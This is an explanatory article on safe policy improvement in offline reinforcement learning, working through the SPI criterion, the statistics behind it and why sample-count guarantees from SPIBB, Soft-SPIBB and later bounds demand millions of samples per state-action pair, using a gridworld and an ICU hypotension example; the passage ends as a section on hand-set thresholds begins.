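# Why safe policy improvement methods need so many trials to validate, and what this means for testing them on real systems

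## What does safe policy improvement promise, and what would count as testing it?

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A hospital or a company already has a way of making decisions, and has records of what it did and what followed. An SPI method computes a new decision rule from those records alone and guarantees that, with high probability, the new rule performs no worse than the old one, apart from a small loss that the user accepts in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) and *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) set out early versions of the problem, and new methods for it continue to appear.

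A guarantee about probability is hard to check because any single outcome, good or bad, is compatible with it. Experiments in this literature therefore use many repetitions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) repeated theirs 100,000 times in simulation. Whether similar testing is possible on a hospital ward depends on what the guarantee covers and what counts as a trial.

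### A treatment policy and its records

Doctors in intensive care first treat low blood pressure (hypotension) with a fluid bolus, which is a rapid infusion, or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension* (2021) and *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) both use past treatment data to look for a better way of choosing between such treatments. This example is concrete enough to use for explaining the field's terms.

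The state is the description of the patient at the moment of decision. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* builds it from eleven measurements, including mean blood pressure, lactate and urine output, plus some features that clinical experts judged relevant. The action is the treatment the doctor chooses. The reward is a number that scores what happens next. People have to choose how to score it, and *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension* reports a different optimal policy for each reward function it tried. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Doctors don't write their policies down this way, so the same paper estimates them from the share of each action in past treatment. If 200 records show patients in much the same state, and 120 of them received fluids, 50 vasopressors and 30 neither,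 the estimated policy for that state is 60% fluids, 25% vasopressors and 15% neither.

A Markov decision process (MDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: what happens next depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The return of one episode, here one patient's course of treatment, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

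r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The 2021 hypotension paper uses a discount factor of 0.98, so a reward 34 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The performance of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over all the patients it might treat. The difference between one patient's return and a policy's performance matters for the worst cases discussed later.

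Real wards do not quite fit this description. Thomas points out that practitioners often model problems as MDPs even when they do not fit. He derives his own guarantees for a more general model, but they still assume that the environment stays the same from one episode to the next. If bacteria have become resistant to a drug since the hospital collected its records, his method will overestimate how well that drug works, and more data from before the change will not correct the error.

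The hospital's records form the dataset. One recorded step (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) is a sample, and one patient's samples, in order, are a trajectory. The policy that the doctors were following is the baseline policy. Laroche and colleagues' methods fall back on the baseline wherever the data are sparse. Thomas's methods compare the baseline's action probabilities with a new policy's and reweight the recorded returns accordingly to estimate the new policy's return. For Thomas's methods, the user also specifies the performance that the new policy has to reach.

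The simplest way to learn a policy from records is to estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and then compute the best policy for the estimated model. Petrik and colleagues note that with a limited number of samples the estimate is unlikely to match the true system. Optimisation makes these errors matter more, because it favours actions whose returns are overestimated. Suppose doctors gave an unusual combination of drugs to two patients in some state and both recovered. The estimated recovery rate is 100%. If the true rate is 50%, two recoveries in a row still happen one time in four, and a large dataset contains many such rare combinations. A search for the highest estimated return will pick the ones that happened to turn out well. Laroche and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where the baseline performed some actions so rarely that even big datasets contained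 certain state-action pairs only once or twice, and the simplest method produced bad policies that relied on those pairs.

SPI addresses situations where trying a new policy, watching it and correcting it is impossible or takes too long. Laroche and colleagues point out that many learning systems run on numerous independent devices at once, and their makers cannot patch them quickly. In other applications, such as crop management or clinical tests, the outcome of a treatment becomes known only after several years. In either case, a bad update could stay in force for a long time. Petrik and colleagues add that the manager responsible for a product, a hospital or an investment does not usually allow an untested policy into use without some assurance of how it compares with the present one. SPI methods are therefore restricted to existing records, a setting called offline or batch reinforcement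 learning.

### The criterion

Write π₀ for the baseline policy and π₁ for the policy that the method computes. The SPI criterion, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is

Pr( ρ(π₁) ≥ ρ(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where both performances refer to the true environment and not to the model estimated from data. In words: the probability that the new policy performs at least as well as the baseline, give or take a tolerated loss ζ, is at least one minus the error probability δ. If the doctors' policy has a performance of 0.70, and the hospital sets ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, then the method must return a policy with a performance of 0.68 or more at least 95% of the time.

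The hospital has only one set of records and will compute only one policy, so "95% of the time" needs explaining. In Thomas's account, the environment, the baseline and δ are fixed, and the dataset is random. The hospital could have treated different patients, or the same patients could have responded differently, and the method would then have returned a different policy. The 95% is a probability over the datasets the hospital could have collected. Laroche and colleagues start from another formulation, which holds the dataset fixed and spreads the probability over the environments that could have produced it. Their experiments nevertheless vary the dataset, as any experiment must to measure a failure rate.

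The criterion is therefore a property of the method, and it guarantees less about any one policy than it seems to. Thomas gives a counterexample, using a version of the problem in which a method may return no policy. A method could return nothing in 95% of cases and a terrible policy in the other 5%. It would meet the standard for δ = 0.05, because it returns a bad policy no more than 5% of the time, yet every policy it returns is bad. A hospital that received one could say that a method of this kind rarely returns a bad policy over all the datasets it might have been given, but not that it was 95% confident in the policy it received.

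A method can also satisfy the criterion easily by returning the baseline every time. Galesloot and colleagues describe ζ as a slack parameter and note that improvement is not necessarily achieved, so the criterion does not require improvement, despite the name. A useful test therefore has to record both how often the method does harm and how often it does any good. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and an improvement rate, the probability of returning one strictly better.

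The word "safe" is narrower here than in ordinary speech. Laroche and colleagues call it an overloaded term and separate four uses: it can refer to errors from limited data, chance events in the environment, whether people can interrupt a system, or exploration in hazardous surroundings. Their work and the SPI criterion are both about the first sense, protection against errors from limited data. The criterion does not forbid dangerous states. It compares two averages, so a policy that harms a few patients badly while helping many others slightly can have the better average.

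Galesloot and colleagues make the same criticism of SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, which departs from the baseline only where there is enough data. It offers approximate improvement over a policy that is merely assumed to be safe. They propose adding a shield, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to a designated unsafe state. In one of their benchmarks, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, the unshielded SPI methods, when given little data, learned policies that failed to reach the goal and contained unsafe actions. Thomas raises a different worry, which no amount of data addresses, that the reward may not capture what people want. A policy can then earn more reward while behaving worse.

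### The statistical terms

Suppose that half of all hypotensive patients stabilise within an hour under current practice, and that 20 patients are treated under a new policy. (The figures in this example are invented.) A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the evidence may overturn. Here the cautious choice is "the new policy stabilises at most half of patients", because it puts the burden of proof on the new policy.

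The significance level is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. If the new policy stabilises exactly half of patients, 14 or more out of 20 will stabilise by luck 5.8% of the time, and 15 or more will do so 2.1% of the time. At a significance level of 5%, the doctors should therefore reject the null hypothesis only if at least 15 patients stabilise. The error probability δ plays much the same role in SPI, where the null hypothesis is that the new policy is worse than the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* reports a Type-I error rate, the rate of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, at or below 0.05 across more than 2,000 repetitions.

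Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. If the new policy truly stabilises 70% of patients, the chance of seeing 15 or more successes out of 20 is 42%, so the doctors would probably miss a large improvement. If the true figure is 55%, the chance is 5.5%, hardly above the false-alarm rate. When a small trial with low power finds no significant harm, that is also weak evidence of safety, because the trial could easily have missed a real harm.

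A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure whose ranges, over many repetitions, contain the true value a stated share of the time. With 15 successes out of 20, the observed rate is 75% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. With 150 out of 200, the interval extends only about six percentage points on either side of 75%. When only the lower end matters, one computes a lower confidence bound. If a researcher obtains a 95% lower bound of 0.8 on a policy's performance, the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a bound that holds. Thomas warns against the common misreading that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. The performance is a fixed number, so it is either at least 0.8 or below it.

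The X% conditional value at risk (X%-CVaR) is the mean performance over the worst X% of runs. A run is one full repetition of an experiment, which consists of collecting a fresh dataset, training a policy on it and measuring that policy's performance. Suppose the baseline has a performance of 0.4, and a method returns a policy with a performance of 0.6 in 990 of 1,000 runs and 0.1 in the other ten. The mean is 0.595, well above the baseline, but the 1%-CVaR is the mean of the ten worst runs, 0.1, which is a quarter of the baseline's performance.

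Laroche and colleagues found that one competing method, which penalises actions that are rare in the dataset, had a very good mean performance that hid some catastrophic runs on small datasets.

The SPI criterion limits how often bad runs occur but not how bad they are, which is what CVaR measures. In the invented example the failure rate is 1%, so the method satisfies the criterion at δ = 0.05 despite its ten disastrous runs. The "worst 1%" are runs, not patients. Each run is scored by the average performance of one policy, and a policy with a respectable average may still treat some patients badly.

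### Samples, runs and live trials

To say that SPI "needs many trials" can mean any of three things, and they have little to do with one another.

| Count | One unit | Purpose | Why the number grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | One recorded step in a dataset | To let a method give its guarantee | There are many state-action pairs, and the baseline rarely visits some of them |
| Runs | A fresh dataset, a policy trained on it, and a measurement of that policy | To find a method's failure rate | Failures are rare, so most runs reveal none |
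| Live trials | One episode in which a policy acts on the real system | To compare one policy with the baseline | The difference is small beside the variation between episodes |

In an example from Thomas, measuring a policy's actual performance used 20 times as many trajectories as computing a lower bound on it. The policy chose which of two classes of advertisement to show to visitors of a website, in a simulator trained on real data from a large company. Under the baseline, about 4.3 visits per thousand led to a click. From 100,000 simulated trajectories of at most ten steps each, or at most a million samples, Thomas computed a 95% lower bound of about 4.5 clicks per thousand visits for a new policy. He then ran that policy for 2 million more trajectories, which would have been live trials on a real website, and estimated its actual performance at roughly 5.0 clicks per thousand.

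All of that concerned one policy, so it could not show how often the procedure goes wrong. To measure that, Thomas would have had to repeat the procedure many times with new data. When he tested his full SPI algorithm on the same advertising problem, computing time limited him to ten runs. A method that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure, so ten clean runs would hardly distinguish it from a method that never fails.

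The three counts are easy to confuse because each run involves the other two. A run uses up a whole dataset of samples and ends with a measurement of the resulting policy. That measurement takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a hospital ward it would consist of live trials on patients.

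## How much data does a guarantee of improvement require?

For a toy problem with 25 states and four actions, the best-known safe policy improvement (SPI) theorem requires about 32 million samples of every state-action pair to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. In experiments on the same problem, Laroche and colleagues let their method depart from the baseline after only 20 samples of a pair, a threshold they chose by hand. The 32 million comes from a formula derived in four steps: estimate the environment by counting, bound the error of each estimate, make the bounds hold for all pairs at once, and work out how much the remaining errors could distort a comparison of two policies. Petrik and colleagues set out this derivation in 2016.

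The toy problem is a 5 × 5 grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves up, down, left or right until it reaches the top right corner, where it receives the only reward, which is 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, every return therefore lies between 0 and 1, and quicker routes earn more. A move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline policy has a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy reaches 0.6.

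### From counts to a bound on the error

Suppose the dataset contains 20 samples in which the agent tried to move up from one particular cell. It went up in 13 of them, went down in one, slid left in four and slid right in two. The estimated probabilities are therefore 65%, 5%, 20% and 10%, while the true ones are 75%, 5%, 10% and 10%. The absolute differences add up to 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.20. This sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions, the usual measure of error in this literature. It ranges from 0, for a perfect estimate, to 2. An error of about 0.2 is typical for 20 samples in this grid.

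A guarantee can't rest on the typical error, because the data might be unlucky. It needs a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how often an estimate from N samples strays far from the truth. Petrik and colleagues use one that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For an environment with S states, the probability that the L1 distance reaches some value e is at most

2^S · exp(−N·e² / 2).

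The second factor shrinks quickly as N grows, but the first explains much of what follows. If the estimate is off by e in total, it puts at least e/2 too much probability on some group of states. For any one group, each observation is a yes-or-no outcome, and a standard inequality shows that the probability of overestimating the share of successes by at least e/2 after N observations is at most exp(−N·e²/2). Nobody knows beforehand which group will be the bad one, so the bound has to cover all 2^S groups that S states can form.

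So far this concerns one state-action pair. The grid has 25 × 4 = 100 of them, and an optimiser will seek out any pair whose estimate happens to be too favourable, so the bounds must hold everywhere at once. The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the user accepts an overall error probability δ of 0.1, each of the 100 pairs may fail with a probability of 0.001. Setting the expression above equal to that allowance and solving for e gives, for A actions,

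e = √( (2/N) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Petrik and colleagues have the same expression without the first 2 inside the logarithm. They assume that the rewards are known, while Laroche and colleagues estimate them too, and the extra 2 leaves room for those errors.

In the grid, the logarithm is 24.9, of which 17.3 comes from the 2^25 groups of states and 7.6 from everything else, including δ. With N = 20, the formula gives e = 1.58. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so this bound rules out very little, and it is about seven times the typical error. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every group of states and every pair simultaneously.

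### From the error to the loss

A hospital needs to know how well a policy will perform, so the last step converts e, the error in the estimated transition probabilities, into an error in expected return. Let Vmax be the largest return, in absolute value, that the environment allows (1 in the grid). If the estimated probabilities for a single step are off by e, the expected value of what comes after that step is off by at most e·Vmax. Laroche and colleagues allow another e·Vmax for error in the reward, which makes 2e·Vmax for one step.

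Each later step can add another error, discounted by a further factor of γ. The total error is at most 2e·Vmax · (1 + γ + γ² + …). The series in brackets sums to 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95, so the estimate of any given policy's performance is off by at most 2e·Vmax/(1−γ).

SPI compares two policies, and in the worst case the estimate flatters the new one and undersells the baseline. The possible loss doubles once more, to 4e·Vmax/(1−γ). Setting this equal to the tolerated loss ζ, inserting the formula for e and solving for N gives the number of samples that each pair needs:

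N = 32·Vmax² / ( ζ²·(1−γ)² ) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ).

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) write the requirement in this form in *More for Less*. For the grid with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm it multiplies is 24.9, which gives 31.9 million samples per pair. Covering all 100 pairs would take more than three billion steps even if the baseline visited them equally often, which it does not. Equivalently, the L1 error of every estimate (the total error over all the places where a move might end) has to stay below 0.00125, or an eighth of a percentage point.

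The constant 32 may be too large. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one factor of 2 in their error bound is an artefact of the proof, but have not shown it. Removing it would divide the requirement by four, to about 8 million. Their paper also includes an older condition, which follows from a theorem of Petrik and colleagues and applies when all pairs are well sampled. That condition has 8 in place of 32, so it also requires about 8 million.

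The formula also shows which wishes are expensive. The table starts from the grid and changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Samples per pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 million | |
| Error probability δ from 0.1 to 0.001 | 38 million | δ is inside the logarithm |
| Tolerated loss ζ from 0.1 to 0.01 | 3.2 billion | Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data |
| Discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 | 800 million | Errors accumulate over 100 steps instead of 20, and the effect is squared |
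| Largest return Vmax from 1 to 2 | 128 million | Each error can cost twice as much, and the effect is squared |
| States from 25 to 100 | 100 million | The logarithm of 2^S grows in proportion to S |

Making a guarantee more certain takes little extra data, but tightening its limit on how much worse the new policy could be takes far more. Cutting the permitted failure probability by a factor of 100 requires less than a fifth more data, because the exponential in the concentration inequality makes large errors rare very quickly. Tightening the limit takes more data, even with a better proof, because the error of any average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many.

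The row for the discount factor understates the difficulty in many applications. In the grid, the agent can collect only one reward, so Vmax stays at 1 whatever γ is. In an environment that can give a reward of up to 1 at every step, the only general limit on the return is 1/(1−γ). Vmax then also grows with the horizon, so the requirement grows with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Using this general limit for the grid would give a Vmax of 20 and a requirement of nearly 13 billion samples per pair.

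The dependence on the number of states seems less necessary. Wienhöft and colleagues point out that the exponent in 2^S represents the number of states that can follow a given state and action, and that setting it to S assumes any state might follow any other. A move in the grid can end in at most four cells. If those cells were known in advance, 2^25 would shrink to 2^4 and the requirement would fall to 13 million. Tighter bounds reduce the same overcount, but the factor of 1.28 million in front of the logarithm remains.

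The hypotension example shows how much data the formula can require outside a grid. Suppose a hospital describes its patients by eleven measurements, each recorded only as high or low, which gives 2^11 = 2,048 states. With three possible treatments, a discount factor of 0.98, returns between 0 and 1, a tolerated loss of 0.02 and an error probability of 0.05, the formula requires about 290 billion samples of each treatment in each state. A description this crude would probably be useless to a doctor, and a finer one would require more samples.

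### The weakest pair

When a requirement applies to every pair, one rarely tried action can also make the guarantee useless for the whole policy. Petrik and colleagues prove a bound for methods that simply optimise in the estimated model, and this bound depends on the largest error over all pairs. Laroche and colleagues note that the largest error would have been 2, the maximum, in all their own experiments, so the bound would have been uninformative however much was known about the other pairs.

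Petrik and colleagues tried to get around this with robust Markov decision processes. A robust method evaluates a policy on the set of all models within the error bounds, rather than on one estimated model. With probability 1 − δ, the true environment is in that set, so a policy that beats the baseline in every model of the set also beats it in reality.

The usual way to apply this idea is to find the policy with the best worst case, and to keep the baseline unless that worst case is better than the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues use an example with two states to show that this test can reject a policy that is certain to be better. In the first state, the effects of actions are known exactly, and a better choice than the baseline's would add 1 to the return. In the second, the outcome could be anywhere between −10 and +10, and the baseline already acts optimally. A policy that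 corrects the mistake in the first state and copies the baseline in the second has a return between −9 and +11, while the baseline's is between −10 and +10. The test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by exactly 1 whatever the outcome in the second state.

The remedy is to compare each candidate policy with the baseline in the same model, and to choose the candidate whose smallest advantage across the possible models is largest. Petrik and colleagues call this minimising robust baseline regret. It lets a policy keep the baseline's behaviour where the model is uncertain and improve on it elsewhere. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Their practical algorithm simplifies the problem by assuming that the model contains no error for the actions the baseline takes.

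Laroche and colleagues object that assuming no error for the baseline's actions is very restrictive. When the baseline takes every action in every state at least occasionally, as it did in all their experiments, this means assuming no error at all, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary optimisation in the estimated model. Its guarantee also depends on a conservative safety test, which consistently failed in their experiments.

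Knowledge from outside the data can reduce the amount of data needed more than a better algorithm can. In another experiment, Petrik and colleagues computed when to charge and discharge a battery as energy prices changed. Physics describes the battery well, so they had to estimate only the transitions between ten price levels, although the full problem had 1,000 state-action pairs. Hospitals have no comparably good model of how a patient responds to a vasopressor.

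### Copying the baseline where data are thin

SPI with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, keeps the idea of falling back on the baseline state by state and makes it easy to compute. The user chooses a count threshold N∧. For every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ samples, the new policy must use the same probability as the baseline. The method may distribute the remaining probability in each state freely among the actions with enough samples.

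The computation starts from the baseline policy and repeats two steps until the policy stops changing. First, it uses the estimated model to calculate the value of each action in each state, assuming the current policy chooses all later actions. Then it updates the policy in every state. State-action pairs on the list keep their baseline probability, and the remaining probability goes to the most valuable action that is not on the list.

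Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such update for a single state with four actions. The last column belongs to a variant of the method.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | At least N∧ samples? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

Ordinary optimisation would choose action 4 every time, because it has the highest estimated value. SPIBB leaves it at 20%, since the estimate rests on too few samples and may be a fluke. For the same reason it leaves action 1 at 10%, although that action looks bad. Actions 2 and 3 have enough samples, so SPIBB moves their combined 70% to action 3. By the estimated values, this raises the state's expected return from 2.6 to 3.0. Ordinary optimisation would raise it to 4.0, but that figure depends entirely on the unreliable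 estimate for action 4.

The variant may use a rare action less often than the baseline does, or drop it if it looks bad, but may not use it more often. It therefore also moves the 10% of action 1 to action 3, and the expected return becomes 3.2. The guarantee does not apply to the variant, because an action that looks bad on three samples may be good.

SPIBB can have a guarantee even though the estimates for the listed pairs may be very wrong, because its proof avoids estimating those pairs separately. The proof treats "take a well-sampled action, then do as the baseline does until the next free choice" as one long action. The dataset contains at least N∧ examples of each long action, because the baseline produced the data and behaved this way after every well-sampled action. The concentration inequality then applies to the long actions, and the rest of the derivation is the same as before.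 This argument holds only if the baseline policy produced the data, so it would not cover records that a hospital pooled from wards with different habits.

The theorem of Laroche and colleagues then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

ζ = 4·Vmax/(1−γ) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − G.

Here G is the estimated gain, the difference between the two policies' performances in the estimated model. Nobody knows G before running the method, so Wienhöft and colleagues set it to zero when they calculate the required number of samples. In some copies of the paper, the theorem has the logarithm outside the square root, but the derivation in the appendix puts it inside.

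This bound is much like the earlier one, except that in SPIBB the user sets the sample count it depends on, N∧. In Petrik and colleagues' bound, that count is the smallest in the dataset, which the user can't change. A SPIBB user with too little data for some pairs can keep N∧ high and the guarantee strong, and the only drawback is that the new policy copies the baseline in more places. If no pair reaches the threshold, the method returns the baseline itself.

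### What the theorem certifies at N∧ = 20

With N∧ at 32 million, the method would return the baseline for any dataset anyone is likely to have. Laroche and colleagues therefore recommend a value "large enough to ensure safety and small enough to ensure improvement". Their results on the grid include N∧ = 20, and they use 10 for randomly generated environments.

With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.1 as before, the square root in the theorem is 1.58 and the factor in front of it is 80. The permitted loss is therefore about 126, minus an estimated gain of at most 1. (With the misprinted formula it would be about 631.) Since returns in the grid lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline's performance is 0.4, no policy can lose more than 0.4. The theorem is still true at N∧ = 20, but every policy satisfies it.

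Lowering the confidence doesn't make the bound useful. Even δ = 1, which means no confidence at all, would reduce the permitted loss only to 120. The bound has to fall below 0.4 before it excludes any policy that the grid allows, which takes about 2 million samples per pair, ignoring the estimated gain.

SPIBB's real losses at N∧ = 20 may be small, although the theorem gives no reason to think so. The bound covers the worst environment of a given size and assumes that every error at every step favours the new policy and counts against the baseline. In practice many errors cancel. The typical L1 error with 20 samples was about 0.2, but even if one could guarantee that figure for all pairs, the last step of the derivation would turn it into a permitted loss of 16. Much of the excess therefore comes from how the proof adds up errors over time, not from the estimates themselves.

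With a very good baseline in the randomly generated environments, the worst 1% of SPIBB's runs fell below the baseline by, on average, about half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. Laroche and colleagues comment that the theory predicts this loss, because the theorem guarantees improvement only up to ζ. But at N∧ = 10 the theorem permits a loss of well over 100 in an environment where no return exceeds 1, so it would have been equally compatible with a total collapse.

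Wienhöft and colleagues describe setting N∧ by hand as the standard approach, because the N∧ that the theory requires is infeasible for reasonable values of δ and ζ. They also set it by hand in their own experiments. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, checked the guarantees of several provably safe algorithms and concluded that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

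The proof does support the direction of the rule. Errors shrink as counts grow, so it makes sense to trust well-sampled pairs and copy the baseline elsewhere, and raising N∧ makes the method more cautious. But the proof doesn't establish whether a threshold of 5, 20 or 500 is enough. Laroche and colleagues answered that question by trying different values in environments whose true transition probabilities they knew, and measuring the resulting policies. Evidence that the method is safe as people use it has to come from such experiments. In theirs, the variant without a guarantee was safer over repeated runs than the version with one.

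### A softer rule and a failed assumption

The threshold is oddly abrupt. At N∧ = 20, the method cannot change the probability of a pair with 19 samples, but with one more sample it may set that probability anywhere from 0 to 100%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a method called Soft-SPIBB, which may change the probability of any action. Soft-SPIBB multiplies the size of each change by the error bound for that action, and the sum of these products in each state must stay within a limit that the user sets.

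As an invented example, suppose two common treatments each have an error bound of 0.2, a rare one has a bound of 1.0, and the budget is 0.12. Moving one percentage point from one common treatment to the other uses 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.004 of the budget, so the method can move 30 points. Moving one point from a common treatment to the rare one uses 0.012, so the method can move only 10 points. The method therefore allows small risks on uncertain actions, which SPIBB forbids.

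Nadjahi and colleagues offered two theorems in support. The first limits the loss of any policy that stays within the budget and whose choices in every state look at least as good as the baseline's, assuming the baseline is followed afterwards. They regarded the second requirement as too conservative, and the full algorithm need not satisfy it. The other theorem replaces that requirement with an assumption about the environment and the data. It assumes that, for any state-action pair, the error bound of the next pair under the baseline is on average at most κ times that of the current pair, where κ is a constant smaller than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, 1/γ is about 1.05, so uncertainty may grow by no more than about 5% from one step to the next.

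Scholl's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2021), showed that this cannot hold in general. The simplest failure occurs when the dataset lacks a pair that the baseline could reach. That pair's count is zero, so its error bound is infinite, and so is the average for any observed pair that might lead to it. Scholl found that this happens in almost every experiment until the dataset is large enough to contain every possible pair.

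Capping the error bound at 2, the largest possible L1 distance, would repair that case, so Scholl constructed a second counterexample in which every pair appears in the data. A single action leads from a start state to one of several equally likely end states. With two end states and 100 visits to the start, each end state receives about 50 visits. Error bounds shrink with the square root of the count, so the bounds at the end states are √2, or about 1.41, times the bound at the start, while the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. An uneven split makes the average bound at the end states even larger. The factor also grows with the number of end states, so for any discount factor, some environment of this kind breaks the assumption regardless of the baseline or the size of the dataset.

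Forks like this are common. When patients who received the same treatment develop differently, each later state tends to have fewer records than the one before. Other paths may lead into the same states and add the missing records, so the assumption does not necessarily fail everywhere. But Scholl reports that it also failed in the randomly generated environments that Nadjahi and colleagues used in their experiments, and Wienhöft and colleagues, citing the later paper, write that it "rarely holds".

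The first theorem also needed correction. Scholl found that it does not apply even to a version of the algorithm that stops after a single update, although Nadjahi and colleagues had believed it did. Scholl and colleagues then restricted the algorithms until a corrected theorem applied, and called the restricted versions Adv-Soft-SPIBB. These are provably safe, but their bounds are among those that need huge amounts of data to be useful.

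In Scholl and colleagues' experiments on two benchmarks, the best-performing algorithm in the SPIBB family was Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a heuristic adaptation that outperformed both the original and the corrected versions. Scholl's thesis describes it as both very safe and high-performing, based on repeated simulation.

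## Has newer work brought the data requirement within reach?

For an environment with 100 states and four actions, the SPIBB formula requires about 100 million samples of every state-action pair to limit the loss to 0.1 with 90% confidence. The best general bound published since lowers this to about 16 million, which is still far more than most real systems record. Larger reductions require knowledge of the environment, such as which actions have the same probabilities. That knowledge can reduce the data required by a factor of 100 or more, but most of the published gains come from experiments with thresholds set by hand, at which the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

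### Splitting outcomes into yes-or-no steps

The original requirement grows with the number of states because the proof has to cover all 2^S groups of states in which an action might end. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the environment so that every action has at most two outcomes.

As an invented example, suppose a vasopressor stabilises 60% of patients in some state, leaves 30% unchanged and makes 10% worse. In the rewritten model, the treatment leads to "stable" with probability 60% or to an auxiliary state, meaning "not stable", with probability 40%. From the auxiliary state, the patient moves to "unchanged" with probability 0.30/0.40 = 75% or to "worse" with probability 25%. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original 30% and 10%. The auxiliary state offers only one action, brings no reward and adds no discounting, so every policy performs exactly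 as well in the new model as in the old one. An action with k possible outcomes needs k − 2 auxiliary states.

The records change in the same way. If 12 of 20 patients stabilised, 6 stayed the same and 2 got worse, the first step has 20 observations (12 against 8) and the second has 8 (6 against 2). The new dataset has more entries but no more information, as Wienhöft and colleagues stress.

The benefit lies in the proof. A step with two outcomes has only 2² = 4 groups to cover instead of 2^S. In exchange, the union bound has to cover more steps, because the rewritten model can have up to S²·A states, but this number enters only through a logarithm. The requirement becomes

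N = 32·Vmax² / ( ζ²·(1−γ)² ) · log( 8·S²·A² / δ ).

Nobody has to build the rewritten model. A user runs SPIBB unchanged and reads the guarantee from the new formula.

With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, ζ = 0.1 and returns of at most 1, the fraction is 1.28 million, as it was for the grid. In the SPIBB formula, the logarithm is 78.3, including 69.3 from the 2^100 groups, and the result is 100 million samples per pair. In the new formula, the logarithm is 16.4 and the result is 21 million samples per pair. The new formula applies the original pair's sample count to every step, although later steps have fewer observations (eight instead of 20 in the example), so this part of the argument most needs a careful check.

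Two-outcome steps also allow a more exact calculation of the error. The concentration inequality behind both formulas has to work for distributions of any shape, whereas the uncertainty about a single yes-or-no probability has a known form. If all values from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after k₁ successes and k₂ failures a beta distribution with the parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1 describes how plausible each value is now. For 12 successes and eight failures, 95% of this distribution lies between about 38% and 78%. The interval is widest when successes and failures are equally common, so Wienhöft and colleagues use that case to find a threshold that is always sufficient. It has no closed formula, but a computer can search for it. (Their theorem omits a factor of 2 that their summary table includes. The figures below follow the table.)

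Because of the assumption about what is plausible beforehand, the probability in this version is spread over possible environments and not over possible datasets.

The following table shows the three calculations for environments of different sizes, all with the settings above. The last row is the hospital with eleven high-or-low measurements.

| Environment | SPIBB formula | Two-outcome formula | Beta intervals |
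|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 25 states | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 states | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 states | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |
| Hospital, 2,048 states | 290 billion | 4.5 billion | 3.7 billion |

The improvement is large where the old formula was at its worst. For the grid, however, it lowers the requirement only a little more than using the old formula and knowing which four cells a move can end in, which would give 13 million. The factor in front of the logarithm, which alone exceeds a million, stays the same.

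Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that even with 100 states, their methods need over 10 million samples per pair, which they call "infeasible in practice". They also write that the two-outcome formula is better by a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their own formulas give a factor of about 5 there and reach 10 only near 250 states.

### The same guarantee at a lower threshold

Because even the new thresholds were too high to meet, Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds indirectly. They set SPIBB's threshold by hand, calculated the loss it permits, and looked for the lower thresholds that permit the same loss under the new bounds. Then they ran SPIBB with each threshold.

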